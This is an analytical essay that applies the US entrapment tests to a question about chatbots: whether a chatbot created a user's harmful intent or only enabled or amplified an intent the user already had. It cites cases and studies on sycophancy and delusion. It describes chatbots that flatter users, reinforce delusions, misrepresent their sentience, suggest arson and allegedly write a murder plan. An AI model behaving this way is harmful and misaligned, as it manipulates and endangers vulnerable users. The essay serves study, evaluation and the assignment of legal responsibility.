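# Did the AI create the intent? Telling induced harm from harm a user was already disposed to commit

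## What it means for an AI to induce a harm and not just enable it

Some people have hurt themselves or attacked someone else after long conversations with an AI chatbot, a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to converse in writing. In some of these cases, the chatbot may have given the person the idea. In others, it may have strengthened an idea the person already had, or helped with a plan that existed before the first message. Criminal courts have dealt with a similar problem for almost a century, in cases where undercover police helped bring about the crimes being prosecuted.

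In two invented cases, a man talks to a chatbot and then burns down his former employer's empty warehouse. Karl loses his job in March and decides that week to set the fire. In April he tells a chatbot what he is going to do and asks for help with the planning, and the chatbot helps. Owen also loses his job and goes to a chatbot to complain. He is furious, but he talks about lawyers and references. For three weeks the chatbot tells him that he is right, that the company humiliated him on purpose, and that people like his old boss only learn by losing something. Then one night it writes that a fire would teach them, though Owen has never mentioned fire. He burns down the warehouse four days later.

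An investigator who saw only the warehouse could not tell these cases apart. They differ in what would have happened if the conversation had gone differently or never taken place. Without the chatbot, Karl would still have tried to burn the warehouse, while Owen, as the story sets him up, would have hired a lawyer.

### Three categories of harm

Owen's fire is an *induced harm*, one the user would not have intended without the AI conversation. Karl's is an *enabled harm*, because he already intended it and the AI gave him information or help, or did not resist. If Owen had lain awake picturing the warehouse on fire before he first opened the chatbot, and its flattery had then led him to set a date, the fire would be an *amplified harm*, one the user already had some disposition towards and which the AI strengthened, hastened or made worse. Without the chatbot, Owen would still have had the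 wish, but he would have acted on it later, done less damage or never acted at all.

Given that last possibility, calling a harm "amplified" does not mean it would have happened anyway. The boundary between amplified and induced harm is also blurred, because someone who had idly imagined an act but would never have intended it without the chatbot fits both definitions. It seems better to record both facts about such a person than to force the case into one category.

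The harms include crimes against other people and self-harm. The legal tests were developed for crimes, so the analogy is looser for self-harm, but in both cases the causal question is whether the AI created the intent.

A middle category is useful mostly because real people rarely start with as little disposition to harm as Owen or as much as Karl. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists reported cases with each user's earlier vulnerability and the role the AI played. The entries for vulnerability range from bipolar disorder and previous drug-induced psychosis to "none reported". In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a similar catalogue, the entry for a chatbot that endorsed an assassination plan reads "strengthened commitment and progression from ideation to planning", which neither "induced" nor "enabled" describes well.

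The largest set of such accounts so far shows how hard they are to sort. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that a support group had gathered from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Clinically experienced raters suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of the reports and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4%. People chose to send in these accounts, nobody verified them, and Morrin and colleagues state that they cannot show causation. The raters also agreed poorly about which illnesses were new, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A case can also look new simply because nobody asked about earlier diagnoses. The form for relatives and friends had no such question, and 8.9% of them mentioned an earlier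 psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of people writing about themselves.

Illness, loneliness or heavy drug use makes a person easier to influence, but it is not a disposition towards arson or suicide. An AI can still induce harm, and not just enable it, when the user is a man with a psychotic disorder who has never thought of hurting anyone.

Anyone who says Karl "would have done it anyway" should also say what they are comparing against. He would have burned the warehouse if he had never had a chatbot, but perhaps not if his chatbot had argued with him or urged him to call a friend. Even if a better conversation might have prevented the fire, the harm is still enabled rather than induced, because his intention came first.

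### Who started the harmful turn

A more observable way to sort cases is by who raised the harmful subject. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations with Replika, an app that offers users a simulated friend or partner. It identifies four roles for the AI, based on whether the user or the AI initiated the harmful behaviour and whether the AI took part directly or only indirectly. The last column below is an added interpretation that connects these roles to the three categories.

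| Role | Who starts | What the AI does | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | AI | Carries out the harm itself, for example by insulting the user | None, since the user forms no harmful intention |
| Instigator | AI | Encourages the user towards the behaviour, or makes it seem normal | Induced, if the user had no earlier leaning |
| Facilitator | User | Joins in, or provides tools, resources or assistance | Enabled |
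| Enabler | User | Endorses or encourages the behaviour, or fails to discourage it | Amplified if it encourages, enabled if it merely fails to object |

Zhang and colleagues use "enabler" both for encouraging someone and for standing by, which is confusing. Their distinction between direct and indirect involvement is also inconsistent. For example, they class as a facilitator a Replika that told a user who wanted to drink heavily, "It would be my pleasure to help you." A text companion cannot supply alcohol, so it gave the user only approval, which fits the enabler role instead.

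The sample consists of 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, taken from screenshots posted to a Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Users chose what to post, so the sample presumably favours sweet, funny or alarming moments. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful AI behaviour in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, coded the rest. Zhang and colleagues report 10,371 harmful excerpts in total, or 29.3%, although their breakdown by type adds up to 10,314. The higher overall rate suggests that GPT-4o applied the label more freely than the researchers did. The harmful behaviour ranges from sexual harassment to factual errors, such as calling the French Open a golf tournament. Self-harm and suicide account for 304 excerpts.

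The 29.3% figure is still not an estimate of how often Replika conversations go wrong. A bigger gap for the present question is that Zhang and colleagues give no counts for the four roles. They show that a chatbot can be an instigator, but it remains unknown how often it is one compared with how often it goes along with something the user began.

### Why the first speaker may not be the cause

Zhang and colleagues treat who initiated a harm as a key factor in attributing responsibility, but they also describe harm as something the user and AI construct together, which makes it harder to say who initiated it.

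Suppose Owen had typed that he sometimes felt like burning the place down. People say such things and soon forget them. If the chatbot brought the remark up every evening until it became a plan, the chatbot would have induced that plan, even though Owen raised the idea first. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) distinguishes giving information from convincing someone to commit a crime "who otherwise would not". Such a person may well have been the first to mention the crime.

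Something milder happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted action was rare, at about 1 conversation in 6,000. Anthropic stresses in its summary that the users "are not being passively manipulated", because they asked Claude what to do or asked it for a message to send, and it complied. Yet some users who sent messages Claude had drafted came back with complaints like "you made me do stupid things". Even though they had asked for help, they may have done something they would not have done alone. Their regret is weak evidence of that, since people who regret sending a message have a motive to blame whoever drafted it.

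Checking who raised an idea first can also mislead in the other direction. Karl might keep his plan to himself and ask leading questions until the chatbot suggests a fire. The idea would then appear first in the AI's messages but have no effect on what he intended. Even when a user isn't deliberately steering the chatbot, its suggestion can rework hints the user has dropped for days. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, modelled influence in both directions and separated the chatbot's reinforcement of the user's beliefs from its mirroring of them. They found that the strongest pathway sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. An idea may therefore persist in a conversation for reasons that have little to do with who introduced it.

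Work on police stings raises a philosophical objection to relying on counterfactuals. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017), in *The Concept of Entrapment*, imagine a seasoned criminal who is waiting to talk a man into a crime but is scared off when an undercover officer approaches the man first. The officer talks him into it. The man would have offended anyway, but Hill and colleagues still count this as entrapment because the officer's words did persuade him. A chatbot could play the officer's part, and a violent online forum the criminal's. By the definitions above, the chatbot would not have induced the harm, because the forum would have produced the same intention. Someone deciding on blame might reasonably refuse to excuse the chatbot's maker on that ground.

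### What the law of entrapment offers

*Entrapment* is a defence or bar to prosecution available when agents of the state brought about the crime charged. It typically comes up after a *sting operation*, an undercover operation that offers a suspect the chance to commit a crime. It depends on *inducement*, meaning pressure or persuasion that goes beyond offering an opportunity. The US Supreme Court first recognised the defence in 1932. Under the *subjective test*, a court asks whether the defendant was *predisposed*, meaning ready to commit the act before the inducer made contact. Under the *objective test*, it asks whether the inducer's conduct would have moved a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime. The legal scholar Andrew Carlon, quoted by Hill and colleagues, observed that under both tests a court first considers whether the police induced the crime and then considers a hypothetical.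 In the subjective test, the hypothetical is what the defendant would have done without the encouragement, while in the objective test it is what someone else would have done with it.

No court appears to have applied either test to a chatbot, and no published protocol for testing AI models appears to have done so either, so applying them here is an analogy, and an imperfect one. In Hill and colleagues' definition, which also covers private parties such as journalists, the entrapper plans the target's act and intends to make prosecution or exposure possible, whereas no one supposes that a chatbot is gathering evidence against its user. But Hill and colleagues also distinguish procuring an act from enabling it, and that distinction does apply to chatbots. On their account, an agent who hands over a weapon without soliciting, persuading or inciting anyone to use it has not procured the crime.

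The difficulty of knowing what someone would otherwise have done also carries over from entrapment cases to chatbots. In *The Possible World Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2019), Luke Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, argued that courts cannot know with any certainty what a "predisposed" person would have done in even slightly different circumstances. He wondered whether a heavier breakfast might change the outcome. With chatbots, there is at least a written record to start from.

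That record is the *chat log*, the stored messages between a user and an AI. Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of people who had gone through delusional spirals, and every one contained messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities. A log preserves wording and order far better than memory does, but it does not contain what the user thought before logging on or heard from anyone else.

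Much of what researchers look for in these logs is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) broadly defines it as agreeing even when agreement is not warranted, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition to work on models that favour a user's beliefs over the truth. Sycophancy seems to lead naturally to amplified harm, since the user must first express something for the model to agree with. It could also lead gradually to induced harm, as it did with Owen, if the model goes slightly beyond what the user said each time it agrees.

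### Who needs the answer

Courts need to distinguish inducing harm from enabling it to assign blame, and the cases are arriving quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, on a range of claims. A single suit can involve both inducing and enabling. One suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to kill him. European law already includes a counterfactual condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans certain manipulative AI techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that the ban can apply even if the provider never intended to manipulate anyone.

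Developers need to know whether a model induced a harm or only enabled it, because the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to recognise and refuse dangerous requests would have stopped Karl's chatbot from helping him, but it would not have helped Owen, who never made a dangerous request. His case calls for changes to how the model responds when a user voices grievances for weeks. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

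An evaluator comparing models risks ranking them on the wrong thing. One model might refuse every explicit request for help with a crime but flatter an angry user for a month, while another might do the reverse. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reinforcement of delusions separately from its enabling of harm, which distinguishes two of these failures. A test that uses only users like Karl, who already intend harm, cannot measure how often a model creates that intent.

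## The subjective test: was the person already disposed?

If an undercover officer had written to Owen for those three weeks instead of the chatbot, a US court would want to know what Owen was ready to do before the officer's first message. Under the subjective test, which federal courts and most states use, he has a defence only if he was not already disposed to burn the warehouse. The officer's conduct matters mostly for what it reveals about Owen. The test's name can mislead. Allen and colleagues (1999) remark that neither entrapment test is inherently more subjective or objective than the other, and some judges now treat disposition largely as what a person would probably have done.

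Owen could not plead entrapment if a chatbot had been in the officer's place. The law professor Richard McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, explains that a defendant has no such defence when only private parties tempted him, however unwilling he was at first. But the courts' methods are still useful. Judges have spent decades trying to establish what someone was like before an agent started working on him, and, like anyone reading a chat log, they have had to rely mostly on evidence from afterwards.

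### How a case proceeds

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Mayfield* (2014) sets out the procedure in detail. The Seventh Circuit is the federal appeals court in Chicago, and it decided this case *en banc*, with its full bench instead of the usual panel of three. Under its rules:

1. The defendant offers some evidence that government agents induced the crime and that he was not predisposed to commit it. He does not need much, and the judge must assume that it is true.
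2. If he manages that, the judge tells the jury about the defence and lets them decide.
3. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed. It can also win by proving that no agent induced him, though this is less common.

Federal courts disagree about what counts as inducement. In the Second Circuit, the government induces a crime simply by initiating it, so almost any sting raises the question of disposition. The Seventh Circuit and most others require something more, such as repeated persuasion, threats, appeals to friendship or an unusually large reward. This extra element must create a risk that someone who would not otherwise commit the crime will do so. Under that stricter test, an officer who offers to buy drugs at the going rate has not induced the sale.

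A finding of predisposition defeats an entrapment defense, however strong the inducement. Some earlier Seventh Circuit opinions had suggested that a predisposed defendant might still succeed if the inducement was extraordinary, but the court rejected that idea in *Mayfield*. Strong pressure can still help persuade a jury that the defendant was not predisposed.

### The cases that built the rule

The rule dates from *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), in which the U.S. Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man charged with possessing and selling half a gallon of whisky during Prohibition. As the Seventh Circuit recounts the facts, an undercover agent visited Sorrells with a mutual friend and asked him for liquor, appealing to their shared service in the First World War. Sorrells refused repeatedly. By one witness's count he gave in at the fifth request, and he came back with the whisky a few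 minutes later. A prosecutor could have argued that getting it so quickly showed he was already disposed to sell, but other witnesses suggested that he had no ties to bootlegging.

The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have let the jury consider entrapment. It reasoned that Congress could not have meant the Prohibition law to punish "otherwise innocent" people for crimes that officials had instigated. That is a rather strained reading of a statute that doesn't mention entrapment, as the Seventh Circuit more or less admits. It had a lasting effect, because if the law protects only otherwise innocent people, a court has to find out whether the defendant was one of them. A minority of justices wanted judges to look only at what the police had done, an approach that became the objective test.

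Joseph Sherman's case was harder because he had a record. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherman v. United States* (1958), he was being treated for drug addiction in 1951 when he met another patient, Kalchinian, who was secretly a government informer awaiting sentence on drug charges. Kalchinian said that his own treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman to find him a source. Sherman refused, then became evasive, then hesitated and finally agreed. He bought drugs several times and shared them, charging Kalchinian $15 of the $25 they cost, which covered half the drugs plus taxi fares and other expenses. He apparently started using drugs again too.

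Two juries convicted Sherman, the second after an appeals court ordered a new trial because of a faulty jury instruction. The Supreme Court then held that he had established entrapment as a matter of law, meaning that the undisputed evidence was enough to decide the issue without a jury. Agents had found no drugs in his flat, there was no evidence that he was in the trade, and he had made no significant profit. His two earlier drug convictions, nine and five years old, were too old to prove that he was ready to sell when Kalchinian approached him, particularly as he was trying to give up drugs.

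Two other parts of the reasoning bear on chatbots. The prosecution argued that Sherman hesitated only because he was an experienced dealer being cautious, but the Supreme Court said this argument could not make up for the lack of other evidence. The Court also refused to treat the later sales as independent choices, because they were part of a course of conduct that the original persuasion had produced. By analogy, a user who acts two weeks after a chatbot talked him into something has not necessarily made a fresh decision.

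*Sherman* also distinguishes an urge from a readiness to act. The defendant was in treatment for addiction and surely had some urge to obtain drugs. If that urge had been enough to show predisposition, he would have lost.

The defendant lost in *United States v. Russell* (1973). An undercover agent had offered a hard-to-obtain ingredient to a group making an illegal drug, in return for a share of the product. An appeals court threw out Russell's conviction because the government had taken too large a part in the crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it. Russell had been involved in making the drug before and after the agent's visits, and he conceded that he might have been predisposed. The agent also later seized a bottle of the ingredient that he had not supplied, which suggests that the group had another source. The agent contributed substantially to the crime but did not create the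 intention, so Russell is in roughly the same position as Karl, who had already decided on arson when he asked a chatbot for help.

### Jacobson and the timing rule

Unlike these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) involved agents who spent years preparing someone before proposing a crime. In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines from a bookshop that contained photographs of nude boys. He testified that he had expected the models to be adults. The purchase was legal at the time, but three months later Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit depictions of children by post, and postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookshop's mailing list.

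From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal. They sent him questionnaires about his sexual interests and letters about free expression and censorship. The inspector who played the pen pal used a tactic called "mirroring", reflecting back whatever interests the target had expressed. Jacobson answered some of the mail but dropped the pen pal after two letters. In 1987 each agency offered him illegal material, and he ordered from both. The first agency never filled the order, and the second arrested him on delivery. A search of his home found the two original magazines and what the government had sent him, but nothing else to suggest an active interest in child pornography.

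The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The government accepted that it had induced the crime, so the justices had only to decide whether it had proved predisposition. The majority agreed that Jacobson had become predisposed by May 1987. But it held that the prosecution must prove a disposition that existed before agents first approached him and that did not result from their attention. This is the timing rule, and it defeated each piece of evidence against him:

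- The 1984 order showed a sexual taste, not a readiness to break the law. Many people obey laws that they disagree with.
- His answers to the questionnaires revealed inclinations and fantasies, which hardly showed that he would commit this crime.
- He ordered promptly when the offers came, but only after the government had spent over two years telling him that he had, or ought to have, a right to such material.

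Prompt acceptance can still be very strong evidence of predisposition. The majority thought that if agents had simply offered Jacobson the illegal magazine at the outset and he had ordered it, he probably would not even have been entitled to an entrapment instruction.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent makes a good case for the jury's verdict. Jacobson could have thrown the letters away, but he took both chances to buy and each time said he might order more. In her view, a court should measure disposition when an agent first suggests a crime, and the early mailings had suggested nothing illegal. Otherwise, any bribe-taker could argue that a description of the money had created the wish to take it. The majority answered that its rule was sixty years old, that the government had conceded the point at oral argument, and that ordinary stings would be unaffected.

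*Mayfield* does not entirely settle the disagreement. The Seventh Circuit cites *Jacobson* for measuring disposition before the first contact, but its own summary of the law uses the point when the government first proposed the crime. These points are close together in many stings, but three weeks apart in Owen's case. Owen was looking for legal advice when he sent his first message, and may already have wanted revenge by the night the chatbot brought up fire. For a chatbot conversation, the earlier date seems clearly better because an investigator needs to assess the weeks of flattery. Measuring disposition at the first mention of fire would count the effect of that flattery as part of Owen's own character.

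### What courts count as evidence of disposition

Courts rarely have direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking before he met a government agent, so they rely on indirect evidence. The Seventh Circuit has used the same five factors since 1983. The list is not exhaustive and no factor is decisive, but some factors count more than others.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Character and record | Relevant but never conclusive; past crimes count for more if they are recent and similar |
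| Who first suggested the crime | Little alone, since most courts let agents propose a crime without treating it as inducement |
| Profit motive | Supporting evidence; the lack of significant profit helped Sherman |
| Reluctance that persuasion overcame | The most significant factor, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Nature of the inducement | Important for interpreting the rest: the stronger the pressure, the less the defendant's surrender shows about him |

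Other courts have used longer lists. One from the Eighth Circuit, reproduced in a 1993 dissent in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Hollingsworth*, includes whether the defendant had already formed a plan for the crime and whether he had refused to commit similar acts on other occasions. Both seem more informative than general character, and a prior plan is close to conclusive evidence of predisposition.

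Even reluctance, the sign that carries the most weight, is hard to interpret. Judge Ripple, who wrote that 1993 dissent, observed that drug dealers often hesitate at first, presumably because they fear being caught. And Jacobson won even though he had shown no reluctance to buy.

It also matters when the reluctance appeared. In *U.S. v. Evans* (1991), the defendant yielded on the sixth visit and admitted that he was a willing participant from then on. The Seventh Circuit agreed with him that later eagerness does not rule out entrapment, because an effective inducement may well leave its target eager. It added that second thoughts do not make someone who started out enthusiastic a victim of entrapment. A court therefore learns most from the defendant's early reactions, before the persuasion could have changed him.

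### People who are willing but unable

Some defendants are willing to commit a crime they could never have managed alone. William Pickard, an orthodontist, and Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer and businessman, were two of them. They had set themselves up in Arkansas as international financiers, with no relevant training or contacts. According to McAdams, they were running out of money when Pickard advertised a foreign banking licence in *USA Today*. A customs agent saw the advertisement at a seminar on money laundering and was the only person to reply. He eventually gave Pickard $200,000 in cash, saying it came from gun smuggling, and Pickard wired the money to the agent's bank after taking a fee.

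A jury convicted both men, but in *U.S. v. Hollingsworth* (1994) the full Seventh Circuit held, six to five, that they had been entitled to an acquittal. Chief Judge Richard Posner, writing for the majority, reasoned that Jacobson had never resisted, so he should have lost if willingness were enough for predisposition. But the Supreme Court had described him as someone who, left to himself, "likely would have never run afoul of the law". Posner inferred that predisposition has a "positional" side as well as a mental one. A person's training, experience, job or acquaintances must make it likely that some real criminal would have recruited him if the government had not.

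Posner illustrated this with a man who says he would love to be a counterfeiter but knows nothing about it. Agents buy him a printer, paper and ink, hire his staff and leave him only a button to press. The man is willing, but without the agents there would have been no counterfeit money. Posner still considered someone predisposed if they were ready to smuggle and lacked only a boat, since boats are easy to get.

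Ripple, dissenting at the earlier panel stage in the Seventh Circuit, made the main arguments against this. He thought that ability was evidence of predisposition but not a separate requirement, and he could not see why a person who fully wants to break the law should go free because he is disorganised. Part-time drug dealers could benefit from looking unprepared. Ripple also saw little or no evidence that the agent had induced the crime. By his account, Pickard himself suggested splitting up deposits to avoid reporting rules, and the agent once went more than five months without pressing him.

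Other courts have been slow to adopt Posner's ability requirement. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 1997, noting that nobody is in a position to bribe an official without an official's cooperation. A panel of the Fifth Circuit adopted the requirement, but the full court vacated that part of the decision in 1998 and left the question open because the defendant had never raised it. The First Circuit read *Jacobson* differently. As Posner describes its view, agents may not tempt people in ways that a real criminal typically wouldn't.

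McAdams thinks Posner's reading makes the law more rational, and it is convincing as an account of whether a sting prevents crime. Arresting a man who would never have managed to launder money makes nobody safer. But the reading combines two questions that are worth keeping apart for chatbots, whether the user already intended the harm and whether he could have carried it out without the chatbot. Suppose a user firmly intends to harm someone but does not know how, and a chatbot tells him. The chatbot did not create his intention, so it enabled the harm rather than induced it. Whether the harm would have happened anyway depends on how easily he could have found the same help elsewhere, much as it does with the boat. If he could not have found it, the chatbot's contribution was decisive even though the intention was entirely his.

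### How Mayfield restated the test

Twenty years later the Seventh Circuit tried to clarify the test in the case of Leslie Mayfield. Mayfield had served time for an armed carjacking and was working a temporary job in 2009 when he befriended a colleague, Jeffrey Potts, who was secretly an informer. Potts targeted him because of his record. By Mayfield's account, he turned down an invitation to sell cocaine and then one to rob a stash house, where dealers keep their drugs. Potts raised the robbery every day at work and talked about how much Mayfield's family needed money. After Mayfield damaged his car, Potts gave him $180 for repairs. Potts later gestured at Mayfield's old gang tattoo, which Mayfield took as a warning about what happened to people who did not repay their debts. He agreed to the robbery that day.

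From then on he looked like a committed robber. He recruited a crew, helped plan the raid and boasted of earlier ones, and his group arrived with guns and bulletproof vests. He later said he had been bluffing and had really intended to rob the courier. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider entrapment, and Mayfield received a 322-month sentence. The full appeals court, which had to assume his account was true, ordered a new trial.

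Under the court's definition, a defendant is predisposed if he was ready and willing to commit the crime and probably would have done so without the government, or if he actively wanted to commit it but had not yet found the means. The second alternative covers Posner's smuggler without a boat. The court called predisposition "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological", and said explicitly that a person who has an urge and resists it is not predisposed. It also required a disposition towards the crime charged or something close to it, so having once committed a carjacking does not make a man predisposed to every kind of robbery.

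This test is close to the counterfactual that distinguishes induced from enabled harm, although its alternative for people who lack the means still takes some account of intention. Without that alternative, an incompetent person with a murderous plan would count as harmless.

### Problems with inferring a disposition

The test's most obvious weakness is that courts infer disposition partly from the act that the agents induced. The panel that first heard Mayfield's appeal reasoned that only a predisposed person would join such a dangerous robbery, so Mayfield must have been predisposed. By that reasoning, no one could be entrapped into a dangerous crime. The full court instead gave the act less weight the stronger the inducement was. If the inducement could have moved a person with no criminal disposition, giving in to it does not show that the defendant was predisposed.

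Judge Frank Easterbrook, who dissented, thought the act was evidence of predisposition here. The agents had described a house with three armed guards whom the robbers might have to kill, and he thought no ordinarily law-abiding person would have accepted. A crime's gravity is some evidence about the person who agrees to it, but how much depends on what the pressure would do to ordinary people, and Easterbrook was relying on his own sense of that. Nobody has a well-founded intuition about what weeks of individually tailored chatbot flattery can do, so the act is even weaker evidence of predisposition when a chatbot applied the pressure.

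A person's history raises a different problem. Once a defendant pleads entrapment, the prosecution may examine his past in a way that criminal trials usually discourage, and jurors who hear about old convictions may decide that he is a criminal without looking further. Potts used Mayfield's record to choose him, and prosecutors then used it as evidence that he needed no persuading. One reply is that courts limit what a record can prove, as the Supreme Court did in *Sherman* when it overruled a jury that had put too much faith in old convictions. Judge Learned Hand, whom the Court quoted in that case, gave another reply. He thought that if defendants could point to an inducement and prosecutors could not answer with evidence of readiness, it would probably be impossible to convict anyone of crimes that people commit in secret.

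Hand's argument is a persuasive reason to admit the evidence, but it does nothing to stop jurors from misusing it. Psychiatric history could easily be misused in the same way after a chatbot incident. The courts' requirement that past conduct be similar and recent is a sensible protection against this, since it would direct an investigator to earlier threats against the same person and away from the diagnosis.

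The most important objection for chatbots concerns weak or dormant dispositions. A jury must find that a person was either predisposed or not, but many people are somewhere in between. Suppose one man has a 5% chance of committing a crime in the coming year if agents leave him alone, and another has a 45% chance. Neither is likely to commit it, so under the *Mayfield* definition neither is predisposed, unless he is actively looking for the means. Yet if agents talked a hundred men like the second into the crime, about 45 of them would have committed it that year anyway.

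Lawyers reasonably reply that a criminal court must either punish or acquit, and that it is better to favour the defendant in doubtful cases, as the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt does. A court can therefore accept an entrapment defence without finding that the government created the intent. Jacobson won because the prosecution had failed to prove that he was disposed to commit the crime independently of the government, although the majority also thought he would probably have obeyed the law.

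Presuming no prior disposition without proof of one makes sense when someone's liberty is at stake, but applying that presumption to chatbot cases would be a serious mistake. Every user with little recorded history would count as a victim of induced harm, because nobody could prove what he was like before. The reverse presumption would be just as bad and would favor the chatbot's maker. An investigator doesn't have to reach a verdict, and can say that the evidence points to a weak disposition that the chatbot amplified, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

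### The question for a chatbot conversation

The test starts slightly differently for chatbots than for stings. In a sting, the government approaches the target, but a chatbot's user normally writes first, as Karl and Owen both did. The user's first message therefore has to take the place of the agent's first approach. We can't infer a user's disposition from his choice to write unless we know what he wanted.

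The evidence would also have to come largely from outside the log. In *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court noted that the Postal Service had never checked whether Jacobson was receiving suspect mail from anyone other than the government, so it knew very little about what he did when left alone. A chat log likewise shows very little of what a user does away from the chatbot. His opening messages are the most useful part, since the chatbot has had the least time to influence them, but he may be hiding something or may not yet know what he wants. What he had told friends, searched for or bought beforehand would often be better evidence than hundreds of later messages.

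An investigator applying the subjective test would use that evidence to judge whether the user was ready to commit this particular act before he sent the first message, and so would probably have tried it without the conversation.

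## The objective test: would the pressure have moved an ordinary person?

Even if an investigator never finds out what Owen was ready to do before he first wrote to the chatbot, she can still read the chatbot's messages to him and ask how they would have affected other people. Courts that use the objective test judge a sting in much the same way, by the likely effect of the agent's conduct on a law-abiding person.

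### How the standard developed

The test began as a minority view. When the U.S. Supreme Court recognised entrapment in *Sorrells*, Justice Owen Roberts agreed that the conviction could not stand, but he thought an entrapped defendant was plainly guilty because he had done the act and meant to do it. Roberts thought a judge should stop the prosecution anyway, because courts should not help complete a crime that government agents had instigated. He did not mention an ordinary person, and his definition of entrapment still required that the defendant would not have offended without the officer's "trickery, persuasion, or fraud". But he refused to let a defendant's bad reputation or old conviction excuse the officer.

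Justice Felix Frankfurter introduced the test of how hypothetical people would respond to police inducements in *Sherman*, a 1958 U.S. Supreme Court case. Writing for four justices, he dismissed the majority's theory about what Congress had intended as "sheer fiction". He wrote that police could offer only inducements likely to tempt people who were ready and willing to commit the crime, and not others "who would normally avoid crime" and resist ordinary temptations. He also objected to asking whose idea the crime was. In a sting, the particular crime is always the police's idea, so the question has to be about the defendant's general readiness, which prosecutors prove with his past. Frankfurter thought it unfair that, if officers approached two suspects in the same way, one could go to prison because he had a record.

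Justice Potter Stewart took the same side in his dissent in *Russell*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case. He would have found entrapment whenever agents went beyond offering an opportunity and their conduct "could induce or instigate" a crime by someone not ready and willing to commit it. The majority replied that a man who had planned a crime himself should not escape prosecution just because the same inducements might have seduced "a hypothetical individual".

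By then the idea was in the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law drafted by the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts. Under section 2.13, an official can entrap someone by lying to make them believe the conduct is legal, or by using methods of persuasion that create a "substantial risk" that people who are not ready to commit the offence will commit it. The defendant must prove entrapment on the balance of probabilities to a judge, without the jury.

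The Supreme Court of California adopted its own version of the objective test in *People v. Barraza* (1979). Julian Barraza worked at a drug detoxification centre, where an undercover agent telephoned him several times over three weeks. By his account, he told her that he had spent more than 23 years in prison, was now clean and wanted her to leave him alone, and after more than an hour he wrote a note introducing her to a possible heroin dealer to get rid of her. The agent remembered that they talked for a few minutes and that he was nervous about going back to jail. The court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury about entrapment. For the retrial, it set a new test of whether the agent's conduct was "likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offense".

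These standards resemble one another, but they are not equivalent.

| Version | How strong the pressure must be | Whose reaction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurter (1958) | Likely to induce the crime | People who normally avoid crime and resist ordinary temptations |
| Model Penal Code (1962) | Creates a substantial risk of the crime | People other than those ready to commit it |
| Stewart (1973) | Could induce the crime | Someone not ready and willing to commit it |
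| *Barraza* (1979) | Likely to induce the crime | A normally law-abiding person in the circumstances of the case |

If a tactic would lead one in ten unready people to offend, a judge could reasonably call that a substantial risk, but it would be odd to say the tactic was likely to move a normally law-abiding person. Courts do not work with numbers like these, and the *Barraza* majority cited the Code as support, so the difference may rarely decide a sting case. It would matter a great deal for a chatbot with millions of users, because messages that moved one unready user in ten thousand would not be "likely" to move any particular user but could still cause many deaths.

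The versions also differ in whom they cover. The Code's phrase "other than those ready to commit" the crime plainly covers a fragile or very suggestible person who has no thought of offending. It is much less clear whether she is the "normally law-abiding person" of *Barraza*. The New York Penal Law's *Entrapment* section is closer to the Code, since it refers to the risk that "a person not otherwise disposed" to the offence will commit it.

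### What counts as too much pressure

The California court accepted that police may offer an opportunity to commit a crime and see who takes it, but they may not badger or cajole. It gave two principles for recognising when they have gone too far. The first covers conduct that would give a law-abiding person an unusual motive for the crime, such as friendship or sympathy instead of gain. The second covers conduct that makes the crime unusually attractive, such as an exorbitant payment or a guarantee that the act is legal or will go undetected. Agents may still take reasonable steps to reassure a suspect that they are not setting him up.

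States disagree about some of this. Under Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 18-1-709*, an agent who merely offers an opportunity does not entrap anyone, even if he also tries to overcome the person's fear of detection. A promise that nobody will find out could therefore be entrapment in California but acceptable in Colorado. The California court cited decoy operations as an example of a permissible opportunity, but a Hawaii court found that police use of drunk decoys was entrapment.

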